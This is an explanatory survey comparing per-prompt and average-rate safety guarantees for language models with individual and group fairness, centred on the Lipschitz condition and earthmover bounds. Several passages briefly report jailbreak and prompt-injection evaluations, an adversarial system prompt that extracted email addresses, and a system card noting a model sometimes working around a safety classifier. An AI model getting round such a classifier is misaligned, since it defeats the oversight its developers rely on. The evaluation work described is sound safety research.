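# Safety guarantees for single outputs and for whole distributions, compared with individual and group fairness

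## Two kinds of safety promise, about one output and about many

A safety guarantee for an AI model is a statement about how much harmful output the model can produce, backed by a proof or a statistical test. Some guarantees apply to each output individually, meaning that no answer will be harmful, whatever anyone asks. Others apply to a statistic of many outputs, for instance that at most one answer in a thousand is harmful. Researchers on algorithmic fairness, who study how automated systems treat people in hiring, lending and criminal justice, have used a similar division, between individual and group fairness, for over a decade. They have also worked out ways to "repair" a whole distribution of outcomes, and how such repairs affect the people in it. Part of that work also applies to safety.

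### Prompts, responses and harm scores

A language model can give different answers to the same question. It writes in tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A prompt therefore determines only a probability distribution over responses, and the model is a random mapping from prompts to responses.

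*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) adds an oracle to this picture. The oracle is a test that labels any response harmful or harmless, and it may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. For a fixed prompt x, the model and the oracle together determine the probability q(x) that the response will be harmful. Nobody can compute q(x) exactly for a realistic model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 responses of just 20 tokens. Researchers therefore bound q(x) or estimate it from samples.

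A harm score, also called a "cost", is a number that an evaluator gives to a prompt and its response, where a value above some threshold counts as harmful. A yes-or-no label is the simplest case. *C-SafeGen* (2026) takes its score from a guardrail model, a second model that sorts outputs into risk levels, and averages the score over the responses to a given prompt. Harmfulness has no complete formal specification, as Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER*, so a guarantee covers only what its evaluator can detect.

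The prompts people send also vary randomly. The prompt distribution is the probability of each prompt reaching the model, in testing or in use, and a model's harm rate changes with this distribution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives rates of safe responses on prompts that OpenAI chose because its existing models handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

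### Five promises

With these pieces, we can state five promises, from strongest to weakest. Here α is a tolerated probability of harm, such as 1%, and δ is a tolerated probability that a test gives a misleading result.

| Promise | Exact content | What stays fixed | What the promise averages over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero harm | No prompt can produce a harmful response | The prompt and the response | Nothing |
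| Per-prompt bound | q(x) ≤ α for every prompt x | The prompt | The model's random choice of response |
| Subgroup bound | The average of q(x) within each group of a stated family is at most α | The group | Prompts in the group, and responses |
| Average bound | The average of q(x) over the prompt distribution is at most α | The prompt distribution | All prompts, and responses |
| Average bound with confidence | A test procedure whose stated bound α is correct for at least a share 1 − δ of the samples it might draw | The prompt distribution and the test procedure | All prompts and responses, and the possible test samples |

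Zero harm and the per-prompt bound are instance-level guarantees. The average bound, with or without a confidence level, is a distribution-level guarantee, and the subgroup bound lies between the two kinds. Each promise implies the one below it, except that the subgroup bound does not always imply the average bound. It does if the groups divide up all the prompts without overlap, or if one of the groups is the set of all prompts. Overlapping groups that together cover all the prompts may not be enough. For example, three equally common prompts might have harm probabilities of 2%, 0% and 2%, with the first two in one group and the last two in another. Both groups average 1%, but the average over all three prompts is 1.33%.

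Guardrails cannot guarantee zero harm for much of what people want them to do. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that for some output policies, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs if the model can produce every possible string. The paper recommends promising a maximum error rate instead, and specifying the pattern of use and the kind of attacker for which that rate holds. This means moving to a promise lower in the table. Guards can still be exact in narrower settings, such as when output length is bounded.

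The subgroup bound matters because an average can be far from the value for every group in it. *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, bounds the probability of a safe response to each of ten requests when the request is combined with 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals). If each request with its jailbreaks counts as a group, the average for the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B-Instruct describes almost none of the groups. That average is between 52% and 76%, while the probability of a safe response is at least 75% for six of the requests and at most 21% for three.

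Most published figures about large commercial models are averages. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in third-party content), averaged per query. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports certain rare misbehaviors, such as working around a safety classifier, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Neither company offers these measured rates as guarantees, but they have the same form as the average bound. OpenAI's card also includes a stricter measure for attacks over several turns of conversation, in which the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts.

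To turn a measured rate into a bound, a tester needs a confidence level, 1 − δ. The standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Nazeri and colleagues review. If n independent trials produce no harmful response, the upper limit on the harm probability is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n). For 1,000 clean trials and 95% confidence, this is 0.37%. The meaning of that figure depends on how the tester sampled. A thousand prompts from the prompt distribution, with one response each, give a bound on the average harm probability. A thousand responses to a single prompt, the case Nazeri and colleagues treat, give a bound on q(x) for that prompt and no information about any other.

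### Two models with the same harm rate

Suppose users send 1,000 different prompts, all equally common. Model U has a 1% chance of answering each one harmfully. Model V always answers ten of them harmfully and never answers the other 990 harmfully. Both have an average harm rate of 1%, so both satisfy an average bound at α = 1%. U also satisfies a per-prompt bound at that level, but V satisfies no per-prompt bound below 100%. Whether V satisfies a subgroup bound depends on how the prompts are grouped. If they are divided into ten topics of 100 prompts each, and each topic contains one of the ten bad prompts, every topic has a harm rate of 1%. If all ten bad prompts are in the topic of medication doses, that topic has a harm rate of 10%.

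This does not make U the safer model. Someone who sends U the same prompt 69 times has an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer, whatever the prompt is. With V, 990 of the prompts never produce a harmful answer, however often they are sent. A developer who finds V's ten bad prompts can also block them, whereas U has no particular prompts to block.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers measures that distinguish U from V. It calls q(x) a query's elicitation probability. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries in a sample. It is 1% for U, and 100% for V if the sample includes one of the ten. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 50%, it is zero for U and 1% for V. But the aggregate risk, the chance that at least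 one of n queries produces the behavior when the model answers each once, does not distinguish the models. For 100 queries drawn at random, it is 63% for both.

Wadhwa and colleagues certify something close to the behavior frequency, with a confidence level attached. They tested whether five open-weight models would reveal email addresses from a leaked corpus when given requests with an adversarial system prompt. For every model, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in that distribution had more than a 10% chance of drawing out an address. Because this type of certificate bounds the share of risky prompts rather than the mean harm rate, it can distinguish U from V.

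A test that takes one response to each randomly drawn prompt cannot distinguish U from V, because in both cases each response is harmful with probability 1%, independently of the rest. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the score on a question (here, a prompt) into the question's mean and a random remainder, so the variance of the scores has a part between prompts and a part within them. The variance of one score is 0.0099 for both U and V, but it lies entirely within prompts for U and entirely between prompts for V. Taking ten responses per prompt shrinks only the part within prompts. In a test on 1,000 drawn prompts, this lowers the standard error of U's measured harm rate from 0.31 to 0.10 percentage points, while V's stays at 0.31.

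Standard safety benchmarks nevertheless run each prompt once or a few times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) objects that such a test cannot distinguish a model that refuses reliably from one that refuses once but sometimes complies. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater sampled 100 responses to each prompt. Failures made up about 5.5% of responses at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and 7.6% at temperature 1. Those figures are averages over prompts, so on their own they are consistent with a model like U or one like V.

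In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, using four temperatures with five random seeds. A judge model labeled every answer a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 72% and 82% of the requests received the same label all 20 times, as they would under V. Some of the variation in the rest comes from the judge's own inconsistency, but these models still lie between U and V. Stability also varied widely by topic. 89% of copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, compared with none of the self-harm requests.

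### The parallel with fairness

Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar chances of each outcome. Group fairness requires that a statistic of outcomes or errors be equal across groups. In its simplest form, statistical parity, the outcomes have the same distribution in each group. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) uses the division between individual and group fairness to organize a large catalogue of competing definitions. An employer can satisfy statistical parity by hiring 30% of the applicants from each of two groups, choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. A strong applicant in the second group then has a much worse chance than an equally strong applicant in the first. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) notes that statistical measures give a meaningful guarantee to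 the "average" member of a group, but none to individuals or to subgroups within it. The same limitation applies to harm rates over prompts, which is why an average bound cannot separate U from V. Both surveys concern decisions about people, so applying the point to harmful outputs is an inference from the shape of the definitions. The match is also imperfect, because fairness compares people with one another, so that a model that harmed everyone equally would pass many fairness tests, while safety compares each output with a threshold.

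### Distances between distributions

Repairing a distribution, or saying how far a model's outputs have moved, requires a measure of the distance between two distributions. Suppose harm scores run from 0 to 10. An old version of a model scores 10 on a tenth of its responses and 0 on the rest, and a new version scores 8 on a tenth and 0 on the rest. A coupling pairs the members of one distribution with those of the other so that all the probability on both sides is matched. One coupling pairs zeros with zeros and tens with eights, which gives an average gap of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 between paired scores. Pairing at random is also a coupling, but it pairs most tens and most eights with zeros, and the average gap is 1.64.

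The Wasserstein distance, or earthmover distance, is the smallest average gap over all couplings, which is 0.2 here. If the two distributions are pictured as heaps of earth, it is the least average distance that earth must travel to turn one heap into the other. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any single event. The event "the score is 10" has probability 0.1 in the old version and 0 in the new one, and no event has a larger difference, so this distance is 0.1. If the new version scored 1 instead of 8, the total variation distance would still be 0.1, but the Wasserstein distance would be 0.9.

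If each harmful response from U or V scores 1 and each harmless one scores 0, a randomly chosen prompt leads to a score of 1 with probability 1% under either model. The two distributions of scores are therefore identical, and both distances between them are zero. The coupling that achieves this ignores the prompts, so it can pair V's harmful answer to one question with U's harmful answer to a different one. Any law-invariant measure, meaning one that depends only on the distribution of harm scores and not on which prompt received which score, takes the same value for both models. The models do differ in their per-prompt probabilities q(x), which are 1% everywhere under U and either 0 or 100% under V. The two distributions of q(x) have no values in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum.

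## Individual fairness, group fairness and the bound that connects them

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave individual fairness its standard mathematical definition and proved how much it limits the difference in outcomes between groups.

### The Lipschitz condition

Their setting is a vendor, such as a bank, that assigns people to outcomes, such as which credit card offer each person sees. The classifier M is random. For each person x it has a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes, and it draws one outcome from that distribution. A metric d(x, y), a number between 0 and 1, states how different two people are for the task in question. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

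D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is a distance between distributions, for instance the total variation distance. In words, the chances of two people may differ by no more than the people themselves do. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, illustrates it with two college applicants who have similar grades and test scores and went to the same high school, so that the distance between them is 0.01. One comes from a less wealthy family. If the algorithm gives one a 90% chance of admission and the other 70%, their chances differ by 0.2, twenty times what the condition allows.

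A language model is a random mapping of the same kind, so the definition carries over with prompts in place of people. Dwork and colleagues also note that the condition still holds after post-processing, because applying a further function to the outcome, even a random one, does not increase the distances between distributions. Labeling a response harmful or harmless is such a function. If a model's responses satisfy the condition, then |q(x) − q(y)| ≤ d(x, y), where q(x) is again the probability that the response to prompt x is harmful. Model U satisfies this inequality under any metric, since its q is 1% everywhere. Model V satisfies it only if each of its ten bad prompts is at distance 1 from all 990 others.

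The choice of D matters a lot when harm is rare. Dwork and colleagues offer an alternative to total variation that compares probabilities by their ratio, defining D as the largest absolute difference in the logarithm of any outcome's probability. Suppose one prompt has a 0.1% chance of a harmful response and another prompt is at distance 0.1 from it. The second prompt's chance can be as high as 10.1% under total variation, but at most 0.1% × e^0.1, or about 0.11%, under the ratio version. The ratio version generalizes differential privacy, a standard for database queries under which the answer hardly depends on any one person's record.

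### Statistical parity and three ways around it

For a group S, let μ_S be the distribution of outcomes for a randomly chosen member. A classifier satisfies statistical parity between S and T up to bias ε if the total variation distance between μ_S and μ_T is at most ε. The probability of any set of outcomes then differs by at most ε between the two groups. Prompts might be grouped by language, topic or the people they mention. If the outcome is the harm label, parity means that the groups' harm rates differ by at most ε.

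Real models often fall far short of parity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) compared two models across languages and found that safeguards against jailbreaks were generally weaker outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refuse toxic requests about some demographic groups more often than requests about others. A developer might reasonably respond by equalizing the rates, but Dwork and colleagues describe three cases in which the rates are equal and individuals are still clearly wronged. They write only about people, so the safety counterparts given here are analogies.

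*Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) calls one case "reduced utility". In the culture of group S, the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population it is the other way around. An employer who looks for talent among finance graduates can hire equal shares of both groups and still choose the wrong members of S, because the employer ignores group membership. A safety filter can make a similar error. Suppose a consumer app and a hospital tool each receive 1,000 prompts about drugs, of which 100 have technical wording and 100 are dangerous to answer. In the app, these are the same 100 prompts. In the hospital, the technical prompts come from clinicians, and the dangerous ones come from people using a stolen login and are in plain language. A filter that refuses technical wording has a 10% refusal rate in both places, but in the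 hospital it refuses the clinicians' 100 prompts and lets all the dangerous ones through. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests models for a related error, using prompts that put an alarming word in a harmless context, such as "morphine" in academic chemistry.

In the "self-fulfilling prophecy", a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of S so that their poor record can justify discrimination later. A careless firm that picks members of S at random, like the employer in the earlier hiring example, can get the same result. Something similar could happen when a developer grants access to a model with weaker refusals on cybersecurity. Suppose the developer must accept equal shares of university and independent applicants but vets only those from universities. Independent researchers then misuse the model more, and the developer cites the incident log to shut them out.

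The Lipschitz condition offers some protection here because a qualified member of S who resembles qualified members of T must get nearly the same chance, but the protection has gaps. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) "folds" individually fair scores, reversing their order within a chosen range and shifting everything above it down. If the range is 4 to 6, a score of 4.5 becomes 3.5, 5.5 becomes 2.5 and 7 becomes 3. No two scores end up further apart than before, so the new scores are still individually fair. But if most people between 4 and 6 belong to S, the stronger members of S now rank below the weaker ones.

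The last case, "subset targeting", arises because parity for S does not imply parity for the subsets of S. An advertiser can show an ad to the members of S who are likely to want the product and to an equal share of non-members, chosen from those very unlikely to want it. Both groups see the ad at the same rate, but a click strongly suggests that the person belongs to S. Similarly, a model could have equal harm rates in English and Swahili, with its Swahili failures concentrated in one topic and its English failures spread across topics. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports similar unevenness in real models, whose compliance with harmful prompts varied by the demographic group mentioned. Some models also refused harmless prompts merely because they named a group. The paper warns that raw refusal rates can mislead, since benchmarks mention some groups mostly in toxic prompts and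 others mostly in benign ones.

### From individuals to groups

Dwork and colleagues then ask how large a gap between two groups can be if the classifier is individually fair. Their Theorem 3.3 states that the gap is at most the earthmover distance between the groups, with d as the cost of moving from one person to another. The earth in this case is the groups themselves, before any classifier has acted on them. (In the earlier example with old and new versions of a model, it was the harm scores.)

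A coupling gives a short proof, which the paper mentions in a remark. Let p(x) be the probability that x receives some outcome, such as a harmful response. Take any coupling of S and T, that is, a random pair (X, Y) in which X is distributed like S and Y like T. The rate in S is the average of p(X) and the rate in T is the average of p(Y), because a coupling leaves each group's own distribution unchanged. Writing E for the average over pairs,

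|rate in S − rate in T| = |E[p(X) − p(Y)]| ≤ E|p(X) − p(Y)| ≤ E[d(X, Y)].

The last step applies the Lipschitz condition to each pair. The inequality holds for every coupling, including the one with the smallest average distance, and that smallest average is the earthmover distance. With more than two outcomes, the same argument works for any set of outcomes, so ε is at most the earthmover distance.

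For example, suppose all of S is at one point, a, while half of T is at a and half is at another point, b, 0.2 away. Turning S into T requires moving only half of S a distance of 0.2, so the earthmover distance is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The groups' rates can therefore differ by at most 0.1. A classifier that gives an outcome probability 0.5 at a and 0.3 at b reaches this limit, since the rate is 0.5 in S and 0.4 in T.

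By the same theorem, if no distance between individuals exceeds 1, some individually fair classifier has a gap exactly equal to the earthmover distance, so nobody can prove a smaller bound from the Lipschitz condition alone. The condition on distances is needed because the earthmover distance could otherwise be 5, for example, while two probabilities never differ by more than 1. The proof uses linear programming duality. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) gives the underlying identity, that the earthmover distance equals the largest difference in average value that any Lipschitz function can have between the two distributions. A particular classifier may have a much smaller gap, or none.

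A bound of 0.1 is weak for rare harms. If the harm rate in S is 1%, the bound still permits a rate of 11% in T. Under the ratio version of the condition, the harm probability at b is at most 1% × e^0.2 = 1.22%, and the average over T is at most 1.11%. Dwork and colleagues show that the earthmover distance is still an upper bound for the ratio version, but they leave the exact limit open.

Zhao extends the idea from outcomes to errors. Suppose a system predicts a number, and its predictions for any two inputs differ by at most ρ times the distance between the inputs. Its average error then differs between two groups by at most √(ρ² + 1) times the earthmover distance between the groups, now measured over both inputs and true values. This could apply to a guardrail that predicts harm scores. If its predictions vary smoothly and two groups of prompts are similar in content and true harmfulness,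 the guardrail should be about equally accurate on both.

Group parity gives no comparable guarantee of individual fairness. Suppose S and T each have half their prompts at a point a and half at a point b, only 0.01 away, and a model always responds harmfully at a and never at b. Both groups have a harm rate of 50%, which is perfect parity, but the model breaks the Lipschitz condition by a factor of 100. The proof of the bound averages the Lipschitz constraints on individual pairs, and this can't be reversed because, as with U and V, a group's average rate doesn't determine the individual probabilities. Enforcing parity can also destroy existing individual fairness. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) points out that leaving a system's scores unchanged trivially preserves the distances between them, whereas adjusting them for parity may not. It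 recommends adding individual fairness as a further constraint on the adjustment.

Individual fairness and statistical parity also differ in the evidence needed to show a violation. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) observe in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that two people are enough to prove a breach of individual fairness, if one got in and the other, just as good, did not, whereas no set of people of bounded size can prove a breach of statistical parity, because adding more people can always restore the balance. Similarly, one harmful transcript refutes a promise of zero harm, and repeated samples from one prompt can refute a per-prompt bound. No single transcript can refute a bound on average harm, so a user who has received a harmful answer cannot show from that answer alone that the developer broke such a promise.

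### Groups that lie far apart

When the groups are very different, the earthmover bound permits a large gap between their rates. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, S is a tenth of the population, T is the rest, and the metric, based on something like credit scores, splits everyone into two distant clusters. The low cluster contains nine-tenths of S and an equal number of people from T, who make up only a tenth of T. If the clusters lie at distance 1 and everyone within a cluster is nearly identical, turning S's distribution into T's means moving 80% of the probability from one cluster to the other. The groups' rates can then differ by 80 percentage points without violating individual fairness.

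A vendor hostile to S could exploit this by showing everyone in the low cluster an insulting advertisement, which would drive away most of S and little of T. But if parity were required on top of the Lipschitz condition, members of S would have to get the better offer about as often as members of T. The people in T who resemble them would have to get it about as often too, so the vendor would have to treat everyone nearly the same, whatever its reasons for distinguishing between them.

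The paper's compromise, "fair affirmative action", keeps parity and the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes the condition between groups. It matches each member of S at random to members of T. It chooses the match probabilities so that S as a whole spreads almost evenly over T, similar members of S get similar matches, and the average distance between matched people is as small as possible. It then finds an individually fair classifier for T and gives each member of S the treatment of their match. Some pairs across the two groups will now be treated more differently than the Lipschitz condition allows. The largest excess between each member of S and any member of T, averaged over S, is at most the average distance between matched people. Another option in the paper is to change the metric so that the strongest members of S count as similar to the strongest members of T. Other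 methods move the data until the groups match.

A model that translated each Swahili prompt into English before answering would use a similar method. Translation would bring the harm rate for Swahili prompts close to the rate for equivalent English prompts, however high that rate was.

### Comparative fairness and absolute safety

A classifier that gives everyone the same distribution of outcomes always satisfies the Lipschitz condition, as Dwork and colleagues note. A model that answered every prompt harmfully would therefore satisfy it, along with statistical parity between any two groups. Fleisher gives examples involving people, such as an admissions system that rejects every applicant. Adding the same amount to everyone's risk score also leaves the differences between scores unchanged. Similarly, raising every q(x) by five percentage points would preserve the Lipschitz condition on harm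 but break any promise that had been met by a margin of less than five points.

Ben-David and colleagues define fairness as a comparison between people, so if there is only one person, no decision about that person can be unfair. The decision can still be wrong, and safety concerns whether each output is wrong in this sense, without comparing it to others. This difference affects how one would repair a model. Ben-David and colleagues consider a group of similar people of whom one was accepted and the rest rejected. The way to treat them all alike while changing the fewest decisions is to reject the person who was accepted, which makes that person worse off and nobody better off. Similarly, if a model gives harmful answers to nine phrasings of a request and a safe answer to the tenth, the smallest change that makes it consistent is to make the tenth answer harmful too.

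The Lipschitz condition can also conflict with a refusal policy. Ben-David and colleagues point out that if inputs form a continuous range and the decision is a fixed yes or no, the only Lipschitz rules are those that give every input the same answer. Prompts are discrete, but a long chain of small rewrites can have nearly the same effect. Suppose 100 rewrites, each at distance 0.01 from the last, lead from a question about a safe dose to one about a lethal dose. A filter breaks the condition if it switches from answering to refusing at some point in the chain. A random filter could satisfy it by lowering the chance of an answer by one percentage point per rewrite, but it would answer some dangerous prompts fairly often.

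The conflict disappears if the condition applies only to harm, because a model can keep q close to zero along the whole chain while varying how much detail it gives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which training is based on whether the output is safe instead of whether the model should refuse the prompt. In controlled experiments, this training made answers to dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) safer than refusal training did, with similar safety on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts.

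A comparative condition can still help establish an absolute promise when combined with measurements. Suppose testers have shown that q is at most α on a set of tested prompts, and that every other prompt lies within distance r of a tested one. If the Lipschitz condition holds, then q is at most α + r on every prompt. However, this can require a very large number of tests. Dwork and colleagues measure the complexity of a metric by its doubling dimension, the smallest k such that any ball can be covered by 2^k balls of half its radius. Covering a ball of radius 1 with balls of radius 1/64 can then take as many as 2^(6k) tested prompts, or about 10^18 when k = 10.

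### What a distance between prompts would have to measure

All of these results assume that the metric d is available, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying that assumption one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization might propose a metric, which should be public and open to revision. Eight years later, Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, wrote that the need for such a metric had kept individual fairness from being used in practice, and proposed learning it from the answers of an unbiased human arbiter. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) asks people only whether two individuals deserve the same treatment, on the grounds that experts can often judge this but can hardly say how similar the two are.

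*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) argues that using a machine learning system to choose the relevant features leads to a regress, because that system may itself be unfair and checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric. Equally accurate systems may also imply very different metrics. Even with a metric, an auditor has to decide how close two people must be to count as similar. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) attributes inconsistent audit results largely to researchers leaving this tolerance vague.

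A badly chosen metric can make the condition so weak that it rules nothing out. Räz considers a metric that sets the distance between any two distinct individuals to 1. If the data identify each person uniquely, every classifier passes. The same problem arises with prompts because any two different strings count as distinct, so both U and V pass under such a metric. At the other extreme, a metric that is zero everywhere requires the model to give the same distribution of answers to every prompt.

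Similarity of wording is no better as a measure of distance. *Safety for Whom?* includes pairs of prompts about the same event or institution that share much of their content, with a benign prompt asking for a factual explanation and a harmful one asking the model to advocate or persuade. A distance that determines how differently a model may respond would therefore have to reflect what the user is asking for and what harm an answer could do.

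The closest attempt to learn such a distance for text comes from content moderation. For *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) generated pairs of online comments that differ in the demographic group they mention and asked people whether a toxicity filter should treat both alike. Sometimes it should not, because changing the group can change whether a comment is toxic. For example, replacing "old" with "gay" in "I don't like this movie. It is so old" makes it toxic. Nine crowdworkers judged each of 720 pairs, and 83% to 86% of individual answers favored equal treatment, depending on how the researchers had generated the pair. The majority favored it for 94% to 98% of pairs, though individual workers disagreed a good deal.

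Dorner and colleagues then trained a classifier on 5,490 labeled pairs to predict these judgments. Its best balanced accuracy was 66.7%, where guessing gives 50%, and at that setting it identified fewer than half of the pairs that deserved different treatment. Today's models would probably do better, but their training labels would still come from people who disagree. The similarity judgments were still useful. When the researchers used the filtered pairs to train a toxicity filter, the share of human-approved test pairs it treated alike rose from 82% to 97%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 88% to 86%.

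This consistency carried over only partly to other kinds of variation. A filter trained on pairs made by swapping 50 identity terms treated 98% of such pairs alike, but only 86% of pairs made by a more flexible rewriting method. A test based on a list of similar prompts has the same weakness, because a model that is consistent on the listed variations can still be inconsistent on others. The test also requires a measure of distance between responses. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) sends a model pairs of prompts that differ only in the social group they mention, and reports a failure when the two responses differ too much in meaning. The number of failures depends on the similarity measure used.

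A per-prompt safety bound avoids part of this problem. It needs an evaluator of harm but no metric, because it compares q(x) with α rather than with the q of another prompt. Testers do need a metric to extend results from tested prompts to untested ones, but a fairness metric won't serve. A fairness metric expresses how much difference in treatment is justified, which a society can decide, whereas the testers' metric has to bound how much the model's behavior actually changes from one prompt to another. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) found that language models respond inconsistently to differently worded queries with the same meaning. A distance based on meaning would be zero between such queries, so a tester who relied on it would wrongly conclude that a safe result for one wording covers the others. The paper proposes taking a majority vote over several responses and neutralizing the prompt's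 wording, both of which make the model's behavior fit a meaning-based distance more closely.

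## Is the conflict between individuals and groups one of principle?

When two groups differ greatly under the similarity measure, individual fairness permits a large gap between their outcomes, and closing the gap means treating some similar people differently. Many technical researchers treat this as a conflict between two kinds of fairness and try to find the best trade-off. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the conflict is not one of principle. If the argument carried over to safety, the choice between a guarantee about each output and a guarantee about the average would be mainly technical.

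### Binns's argument

Binns starts with an employer who uses a model to select applicants for interview. The model favors men, so the employer corrects it. A man who is then rejected points to women with very similar qualifications who got interviews. It looks as if the employer must choose between fairness to women as a group and fairness to this man.

The argument's first premise is that individual and group fairness measures can express the same moral concerns. One concern is consistency, Aristotle's maxim of treating like cases alike. It seems to belong with individual fairness, but it doesn't specify which cases are alike. The other is equality. Binns concentrates on luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust if they result from brute luck. This seems to belong with group fairness, since nobody chooses their race, but the metric used for individual fairness can also take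 luck into account. If two applicants have the same exam score but one took the exam in a second language, the metric can treat that applicant as more qualified.

The second premise is that conflicts arise when people apply a measure without stating what they assume about the causes of group differences. Suppose group A applicants score lower on the SAT, a college admissions test, than group B applicants. An admissions panel that thinks discrimination lowered group A's scores by 100 points can treat an A applicant with 1500 as similar to a B applicant with 1600. It can also require statistical parity. A panel that attributes the gap to personal choices can compare raw scores, or require equal calibration, which means, for example, that 70% of the applicants given a 70% chance of graduating do graduate in each group.

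| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity of raw scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity after adjusting for group | Statistical parity |

On this account, the man and the employer disagree about which row applies. Measures from different rows conflict even when both are group measures. Binns gives the example of COMPAS, an algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Researchers showed that it could not have both equal calibration and equal false positive rates across groups.

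However, two measures in the same row can also conflict. Suppose 60% of group B and 40% of group A graduate, and a model gives everyone in B a 60% chance and everyone in A a 40% chance. The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet two applicants with identical records get different predictions if they belong to different groups. In the second row, individual fairness guarantees parity if the adjustment makes the two groups' score distributions identical, because the earthmover distance between the groups is then zero and the theorem of Dwork and colleagues applies. But parity does not guarantee individual fairness, even when measured by the adjusted scores, as the earlier example of random hiring shows.

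Binns claims only that the measures can serve the same principles, so these examples do not refute the first premise. But people who have one kind of guarantee do not necessarily have the other.

The second premise assumes that a panel can settle its assumptions. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people an "essentially contested construct", meaning that people hold different theories of what it is, which also vary with context. Binns accepts that agreement is difficult, and that some decision-makers have no right to settle the matter for everyone else. People may also disagree in principle about which disadvantages someone should be held responsible for, but that is not a dispute between individual and group measures. A more serious objection is that people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a good result for a group answers one member's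 complaint, a question that reached the US Supreme Court in 1982.

The third premise is a reply to those who value individual fairness because it treats people as individuals. In legal philosophers' ideal of individualized justice, a decision-maker assesses each person on their own qualities and circumstances, without generalizing from similar people. An individually fair model does generalize, because it gives everyone with the same features the same prediction, based on how earlier people with those features turned out. Binns therefore calls individual fairness a special case of group fairness, in which each group consists of the people at one point of the metric.

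Calling individual fairness a "special case" of group fairness goes too far if group fairness means statistical parity. Parity between all these tiny groups would require the same outcomes at every point, whereas individual fairness lets outcomes differ by as much as the distance between the points. The two also differ in the evidence they need, as Ben-David and colleagues describe, since two people are enough to prove a breach of individual fairness. An important part of the premise still holds, because no rule that uses only recorded features can distinguish between two people whose recorded features match. Binns suggests that if the real aim is to treat people as individuals, perhaps nobody should use machine learning for such decisions. One could answer that human judges also rely on earlier cases, so they can't meet this ideal either.

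Binns writes only about decisions about people, but the point about matching features also applies to prompts. A per-prompt bound covers everyone who sends the same words. A nurse and a person in crisis might both ask what dose of a drug is fatal, and the same answer could be harmless to one and dangerous to the other. A harm score based only on the prompt and the response has to ignore this difference or average over it. An instance-level guarantee therefore generalizes over users unless the prompt contains enough information to tell them apart.

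### Fleisher's four objections

Fleisher agrees with Binns that developers should use both kinds of measure together, but is more critical of individual fairness, arguing that it cannot be the definition of fairness and should not take priority over other methods.

One objection to individual fairness is that treating similar people similarly isn't enough to make decisions fair, since a college that rejects everyone does that too. A defender could reply that such a college acts unjustly or badly, but not unfairly. The comparative definition of fairness that Ben-David and colleagues use supports this reply. Fleisher answers that a rejected applicant could aptly call the treatment unfair. And if the defender is right, individual fairness is less relevant to making machine learning ethical, because it permits decisions that are clearly wrong. Group fairness also permits such decisions, and *Non-Comparative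 Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) classes both as forms of comparative justice.

Fleisher's second objection is that when researchers build a metric from people's judgments, averaging cancels random errors but not a bias that most of the judges share. Fleisher recommends checking such a metric against group statistics, which can reveal biases that appear only in the aggregate.

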